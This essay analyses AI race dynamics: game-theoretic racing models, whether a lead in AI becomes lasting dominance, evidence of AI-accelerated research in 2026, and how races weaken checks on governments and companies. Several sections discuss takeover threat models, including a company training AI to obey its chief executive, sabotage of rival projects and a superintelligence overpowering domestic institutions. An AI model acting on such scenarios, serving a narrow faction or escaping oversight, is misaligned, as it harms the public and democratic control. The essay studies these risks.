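In this model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly causes its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to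 about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partially, and most of the benefit is lost.

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The comparison between policies is more informative than these figures. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting how fast it develops AI, lowers the risk only to about 54 percent.

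Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Each company wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main case, the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. That share falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. In theory, instantly publishing every research finding would remove both reasons, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would move everyone forward. Real open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

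*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a country is sure that its rival will deploy dangerous AI anyway, it faces the danger whether or not it races, so only the prize affects its choice. The result therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

### When cooperation pays

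People often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Root (2026) starts with this game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual cooperation gives the two countries the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

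Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Holding back together is stable if

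c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating against a cautious rival. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and receive 65 each, instead of the 70 each would get if both held back. If c is 20, the risk is high enough that neither gains by accelerating first, so cooperation is possible. It is not guaranteed, because each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, and both would end up with 50.

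In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Holding back is easier to sustain in this version if AGI looks distant. With the same numbers and c at 5, if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, cooperation survives if joint restraint earns a country about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be 7. An agreement should therefore be easier to reach early, unless the two sides come to believe, as AGI approaches, that the danger is much greater.

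*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If one side does, it either wins the race or loses control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for everyone. When the risk of losing control is low, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a threshold it becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it is confident that the other will. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent risk. The post cites estimates of 10 percent or more from both Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk. One commenter objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death may value winning much more highly, which would raise the threshold.

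The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses under a mutual pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of the rival always adds danger, but the teams in that model cannot choose to stop. Fear of an authoritarian winner is therefore compatible with a pause that both sides can check. That fear does raise the confidence each side needs before it will stop, because a country that pauses alone may be left at its rival's mercy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, thinks neither side could be that confident, since in a tight race either could too easily abandon the pause and rush to build superintelligence.

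A prisoner's dilemma also assumes that one side's choice doesn't affect the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning. If so, a country that cares only about its own interests could still harm them by racing.

Whether rivals should know more about each other depends on whether they can make agreements. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model they cannot, and a team with more information learns only how close its pursuer is. When agreements are possible, each side needs to know whether the other is keeping its word. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what both sides are doing. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make a moderate pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues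 also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### One race or several

All these models assume that the competitors are racing towards the same goal. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh questioned the value of describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the dangers of a race, and of somebody winning it, from the danger of the rhetoric. Even if no race is under way, people who believe in one may cut corners on safety and treat potential partners as enemies. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence, and that American leaders could provoke one by acting as if it were already happening.

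The model by Abraham and colleagues shows how this could happen. When c is high, a government's best response is to match its rival, whether the rival is cautious or accelerating. A government that wrongly believes its rival is accelerating will therefore speed up, and the rival will respond by speeding up, making the belief true. Wrongly concluding that China is racing towards AGI could start a race in this way.

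The US government and American companies both describe AI as a race. The White House called its AI action plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and successive administrations have restricted exports and investment to keep key technology from competitors. Basu reports that by September 2026 President Trump increasingly treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he said were necessary to win the race to AGI.

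China's policy is harder to interpret. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy. If so, the two countries want partly different things and could both do well. But China is also trying to end its dependence on American chips. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from that May's summit partly because China felt less urgency about getting them lifted as it pursued self-sufficiency.

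On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

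The draft is good evidence that Beijing regards some AI as a strategic asset to keep from others, but weak evidence that it is racing to build AGI. A government that wanted only leverage in trade negotiations might write the same rules, and one that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything would have less reason to exempt open releases. The draft is therefore consistent with ÓhÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence, but it contradicts the idea that there is no state rivalry in AI. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the two countries, in an analysis mentioned in the footnotes to the essays by Kreps and colleagues. Companies within each country also race one another for commercial gain, whatever Beijing intends.

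### The argument for going faster

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, rather than from speed. During that period, governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot distinguish defence from preparation for attack. Those states arm in response, and each side may come to think it safer to strike early. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises of this kind, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse than nuclear weapons in this respect, because nobody can count code and datasets as they can count missiles.

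Kreps concludes that a shorter ambiguous period would give rivals fewer chances to miscalculate. AGI could then help by predicting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a sanction. Governments and companies might run separate forecasting systems with shared protocols, and rivals who expected the same consequences would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can roughly gauge each other's AI capabilities from published evaluations, computing power in use or the electricity that datacentres draw. She recognises that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. The editors of the collection ask whether competition would make such openness less likely. This is the weak point of her case, because a secret race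 would shorten the period of uncertainty but make it more intense.

Kreps expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could cut many years of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. If he is even roughly right, acceleration would save little time, and developers would lose testing time when they most need it. If one country built AGI, its rival would not be reassured and might have a stronger motive to attack. Kreps's point about miscalculation still matters for anyone who wants to slow down, because a pause that nobody can verify would prolong the uncertainty she describes.

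### Agreements to slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start".

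The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan applies the model of racing companies to the accord and concludes that it would not slow them, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead. The accord's audits could reduce the danger at a given speed. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which could include the kind of common rule that makes a larger difference in Gan's model.

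There has been less cooperation between governments. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

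Even supporters of US-China dialogue on AI want it to be limited. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating over chips or access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment rejects trading chips for safety commitments and considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable.

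Talks of this kind would not limit anyone's speed, but they could change the conditions that Abraham and colleagues identify if technical experts on both sides agreed on how large the danger is. Verification would be harder, and a technical exchange does not provide it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr seeks stability through mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience, instead of each country threatening preventive war if the other gets too close. Such a threat makes sense only if a government believes a rival's lead could become permanent.

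## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

A lead in AI can become permanent only if it grows large enough to matter and the leader uses it in a way that rivals cannot later undo. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Bostrom's strict definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". If AI cannot provide such an advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the other countries could jointly resist the winner and might eventually catch up.

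### How a gap widens, persists or closes

Suppose two developers make the same progress, but one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's capability is 2^(6/d) times the follower's. That is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year and 64 times if it doubles every month, although in both cases the follower reaches each milestone only six months later.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
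|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The ratio between the two developers stays constant as long as the doubling time does. It rises if the doubling time gets shorter. It falls if growth slows, or if the follower can copy the leader's work faster than the leader did it.

Whether the doubling time gets shorter depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research per month. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the doubling time stays the same, say 12 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as much, successive doublings take 12 months, 9 months, about 7 months and so on, which is an intelligence explosion. If each takes three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.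 *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses diminishing returns to argue that the first superintelligence need not gain decisive power. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, and better ideas do not by themselves give a developer more chips.

An intelligence explosion would also end at some point, and then the follower would catch up. Suppose capability doubles every month for one year, then returns to doubling once a year, and the leader enters this fast period six months before the follower. Over those six months, the leader goes from being 1.4 times as capable as the follower to 64 times as capable. The ratio stays at 64 for another six months while both are growing fast, then falls back to 1.4 over the following six. The unusually large advantage therefore lasts 18 months. To keep it for longer, the leader would have to use those months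 to gain something that better AI alone would not give the follower, such as territory, weapons or control of the chip supply.

The significance of a factor of 64 also depends on what "capability" measures. If it measures how much research a developer's AI can do, a factor of 64 is like competing with a laboratory that has 64 times the staff. It is less significant if capability means effective computing power, which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that effective computing power for training was growing more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead was already worth a factor of more than 5, and it did not give any developer dominance. The paper also estimated that effective computing power grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models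 released about four years apart. That growth amounts to 17 to 20 doublings, compared with six for a factor of 64.

### From a lead to dominance

The best-known case for lasting dominance relies on AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has similarly argued that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Both claims hold only if the doubling time becomes very short and the leader acts before growth slows again.

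Control of computing power could make a lead last longer. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers, and the revenue from better models pays for more chips. A very rich leading developer might buy most of the chip supply in advance, or persuade its government to reserve the supply for it. But the leading AI companies depend on chip designers and manufacturers, which have reasons to keep several customers. A leading developer without its own factories would need their cooperation, or a government willing to compel them.

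Economies of scale also favour a lasting lead, but more weakly. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which a company with many customers can spread among them. Customers who have built their work around one platform may also find it hard to leave, although so far they can switch fairly easily between the leading chatbots. Scale can explain why an industry would have a few large companies, but not why it would have only one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises arguments for dropping AI rules because they rest on the assumption that a temporary advantage in speed becomes permanent.

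MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest account of how an intellectual lead could turn into economic and military power. They argue that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the two are similar, research could speed up enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Automated factories and robots could then build more of themselves, so industry would also grow rapidly.

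An early leader might use this period to buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or put solar farms on the high seas and in space, where ownership is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and which is still powerful largely because of the land it took. Space has far more resources to claim, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A country or company that got there first could dominate the others without fighting them or even making them poorer.

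They illustrate the economic side with a toy model in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising. If one economy is one unit of time ahead, it is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. A head start can therefore widen without any further advantage. But real economies need not follow this curve, and one that runs out of land or energy will stop following it. The argument is stronger if the leader already owns those resources by the time growth slows.

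The country with the best AI might not gain the most from an industrial boom. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that authoritarian countries might grow faster if they can save and reinvest more of their output or are more willing to ignore environmental rules. A country that leads in software could then fall behind a rival in manufacturing, as the American government fears in the Project Fortress scenario.

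### Could a company do it?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, applies the lead-time argument to companies in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI. Software developers already need it to find security flaws before attackers do, and armies and police forces may eventually need it to defend against drones. This defense works only if the defenders' AI is roughly as good as the attackers'.

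Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers will soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. She thinks people might then have to rely entirely on that company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from the same AI, because they would have no other adequate defence.

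The company could then gain power by selling its AI or by keeping it. If it sold the AI to the army and police, having trained it to obey the company's chief executive, the government would in effect depend on foreign double agents. If it kept the AI, it might rapidly develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Cotra considers this plausible only if progress is fast enough. Developing weapons also seems harder, because the company would have to build and test them on territory that a government controls. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the government is more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. That would prevent a company from overpowering the state but would give the president great control over the most capable systems.

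One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. She would prefer to require companies to offer any model they use internally for sale to everyone and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders verifying both.

The sale rule would help rivals and governments see what a company has, but would not give them equal power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies devote about 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as ordinary users have. The rule also conflicts with safety when a model is too dangerous to sell. The company would then have to stop using the model itself, which might be a good result but makes the rule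 much stricter than it first appears.

The AI industry also discusses dominance by one company. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (October 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman prefers an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect all the leading laboratories. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the laboratories or pool their work in an international consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Under the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer would get self-improving AI first and use the resulting wealth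 to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI.

Altman called the plan for a single dominant company "terrible". Long Yue (2026), in a summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Altman included it only for completeness and thinks OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote. Altman told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step.

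Altman's remarks are evidence that the head of a leading company takes dominance by one developer seriously, but not that it would work. The "Eliezer plan" would require governments to allow it, and either chipmakers to stop supplying everyone else or the leader to disable chips that others already own. The consortium would not by itself prevent a concentration of power, because it would replace several developers with one.

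### The evidence of late 2026

The leading companies' public models are close in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If one company were already pulling away from the rest, its public models ought to be clearly ahead.

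However, models with similar index scores can still differ at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that these newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch's staff graded them on the kind of work the staff do themselves.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep for themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Wildeford argues that the acceleration of AI progress is visible only when these models are included. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump but otherwise no change of pace. If companies increasingly keep their best systems internal,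 for safety or for advantage, outsiders will find it harder to know who is ahead and by how much.

The best evidence from inside one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

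The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also cannot check part of the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

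Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic may not be pulling away. A company that doubled its pace for a year while its rivals continued at the old pace would gain a year of ordinary progress on them. There is no gap that large between the public models, so the rivals have probably sped up too, unless most of Anthropic's gain is very recent or in models it has not released. If all the companies speed up together, their order stays the same, but a one-month lead represents more progress than before.

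Google DeepMind's account is less clear. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had seen no significant acceleration of its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

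Both statements may be true. AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress becomes harder, in which case the index would rise steadily only because of AI's help. The October report is better evidence of what had happened by then, because it gives measurements, whereas an executive explaining faster releases has a reason to make the company's AI sound impressive. But the report is weak evidence of what will happen once people no longer have to steer most of the work.

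The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that stage a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

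Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These methods provide little independent confirmation, since several extrapolate recent figures from the same company. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But in recent years other forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, so that record is not a reason to dismiss the dates.

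In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, however, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result covers only one technique, and models have been improving quickly, but it suggests that in October 2026 AI was much better at speeding up human researchers than at replacing them. The largest leads in the arithmetic depend on AI replacing them.

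### What could stop the leader

The need for experiments and construction limits how quickly a leader can use an advantage in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress in mathematics and computer science, where AI can reason or run simulations, and slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly reports that researchers today use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. In the example where the leader has an unusually large advantage for 18 months, it would have to turn designs into working factories and tested weapons within that time. Cyberattacks and persuasion need much less construction, so they would probably be available first.

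MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think that shortages of materials would hold industry back for long. In one of their examples, covering 2 percent of the oceans with solar panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times the estimated total in known and undiscovered deposits. They expect people to extract copper from poorer sources or find substitutes. That may be right over decades, but a new mining industry could take longer to build than the lead lasts.

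Rivals can also steal or copy the leader's work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes algorithmic secrets, and potentially model weights, as poorly secured, and notes that open models and published training methods help other countries catch up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. If capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind that obtains a two-month-old model reduces the leader's advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of 4. The rival still needs enough chips to run the model, so theft does less to close a gap in computing power. Secrets might become easier to keep if AI replaces employees, who can leave for a competitor with what they know.

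Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle to dominating other countries by force. Aschenbrenner believes that the military advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. To overcome a rival's deterrent, the leader would have to find and disable nearly all of the rival's weapons, or intercept nearly all of its missiles, and be confident of success before trying. The leader could lose several cities through a small mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even working towards missile defence is dangerous. A country with an effective defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defence was ready.

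Rivals might also act much earlier, against the AI project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, other states would sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

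This threat could keep the leader from getting too far ahead, but only if governments can tell when a project has become dangerous. Large datacentres are easy to see, but better research methods and unreleased models are not. METR had 11 weeks of access to one cooperative company and still produced a wide range of estimates. A foreign intelligence service would know less, so its government might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Waiting could still look risky, because the leader would get better at defending its systems as its AI improved. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war particularly plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

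Nuclear retaliation and sabotage protect states from one another, but they do little to protect people inside the leading country. Its government or its largest AI company would not need to defeat a foreign army to escape control at home, so a much smaller advantage might be enough.

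## How a race weakens limits on government and company power

A government that fears losing an AI race can escape much of its accountability at home without a coup, through steps that are often legal and can each look reasonable. The same fear can protect a company from outside control, because officials hesitate to slow a firm they think the country depends on.

Secrecy is the simplest example. Officials who hide an AI project from foreign spies also hide it from voters, journalists and most legislators. Judges or a committee with security clearance may still be able to question the people in charge. The secrecy becomes an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense if officials use it to keep these overseers from finding out what they need to know.

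Legislatures also pass laws that let the executive act immediately in wars and shortages and justify its actions later. The Defense Production Act lets an American president direct private industry for national defence. An AI race has no obvious end, so officials could keep using emergency powers for years. If they also merge the leading companies' work into a state project, as in the Project Fortress scenario, the people who should regulate the companies become responsible for their success. A government that is a company's customer, regulator and investigator has several ways to punish it for refusing to cooperate, and other companies will notice if it does.

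Courts and legislatures may also act too slowly to be an effective check. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will quadruple during a six-month court case, and the judge may rule on a system that is no longer in use.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. They accept two of them for the sake of argument. One is that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would require a way to defeat nuclear deterrents and a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up if progress were gradual. The other is that states understand this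 and put their own survival first.

If both assumptions are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might steal the research or attack the datacentres. Better security against theft would give it more reason to attack. Such a sudden jump would also leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something that can defeat armies would be catastrophic. But suppose the United States gets past both dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that its victory would still probably not preserve liberal democracy:

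1. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower anyone inside the country.
2. Only a few people would control it, such as one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment.
3. Checks and balances would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.
4. To avoid this, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command, and it would have to answer to democratic institutions.
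5. A race leaves too little time and openness to design such a system, if anyone can design one at all.

They add that even a well-designed system would come from a fast, secret project without public input, which would undermine the country's claim to be racing on behalf of democracy.

A country that gains decisive power over others may not become authoritarian at home. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its elections, courts and press continued to function. But nuclear weapons cannot run government departments or arrest political opponents, so presidents still needed millions of people to govern. A superintelligence could do much of those people's work, so the nuclear example does not show that democracy would survive in a country that controlled one.

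The law also partly determines how many people are in control. Congress could require officials from separate branches to approve each major use, and engineers could build the system to refuse orders without that approval. A country with a two-year lead might have time to do this. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a rival is most likely to attack when it has no hope of winning the race, so a comfortable lead also raises the risk of an attack.

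Someone who gives democracy a 30 percent chance after an American victory and no chance after a Chinese one would still want America to win, so the danger to democracy counts against racing only if both countries can hold back. Katzke and Futerman think they can, because each would prefer mutual restraint if it trusted the other. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But a payoff of 2 means that victory is worth very little, partly because it would endanger democracy. A government that expected its institutions to survive and valued victory at 8 should hold back only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too.

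Compliance may also be harder to check than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge datacentres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, although they acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient methods would make it less visible. By 2026 the distinction had already blurred, because the same companies were developing the most advanced models, selling them to ordinary customers and supplying them to the military.

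A government or company may need a much smaller advantage in AI to escape control at home than a country would need to defeat China. If AI can't provide that larger military advantage, the main reason for racing disappears, but the danger to democracy remains.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The disputes of 2026 show how the US government treats AI companies when it believes it is in a race, and what restrains it. The legal publication Just Security suggests telling a real security judgement from a pretext by asking whether officials are making an operational choice or imposing a punishment, whether the consequence fits the stated risk, and whether the record supports the stated reason.

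American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

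On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove the products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

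Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted an injunction on 26 March, noting that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misapplied the law. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it could not trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal.

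On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

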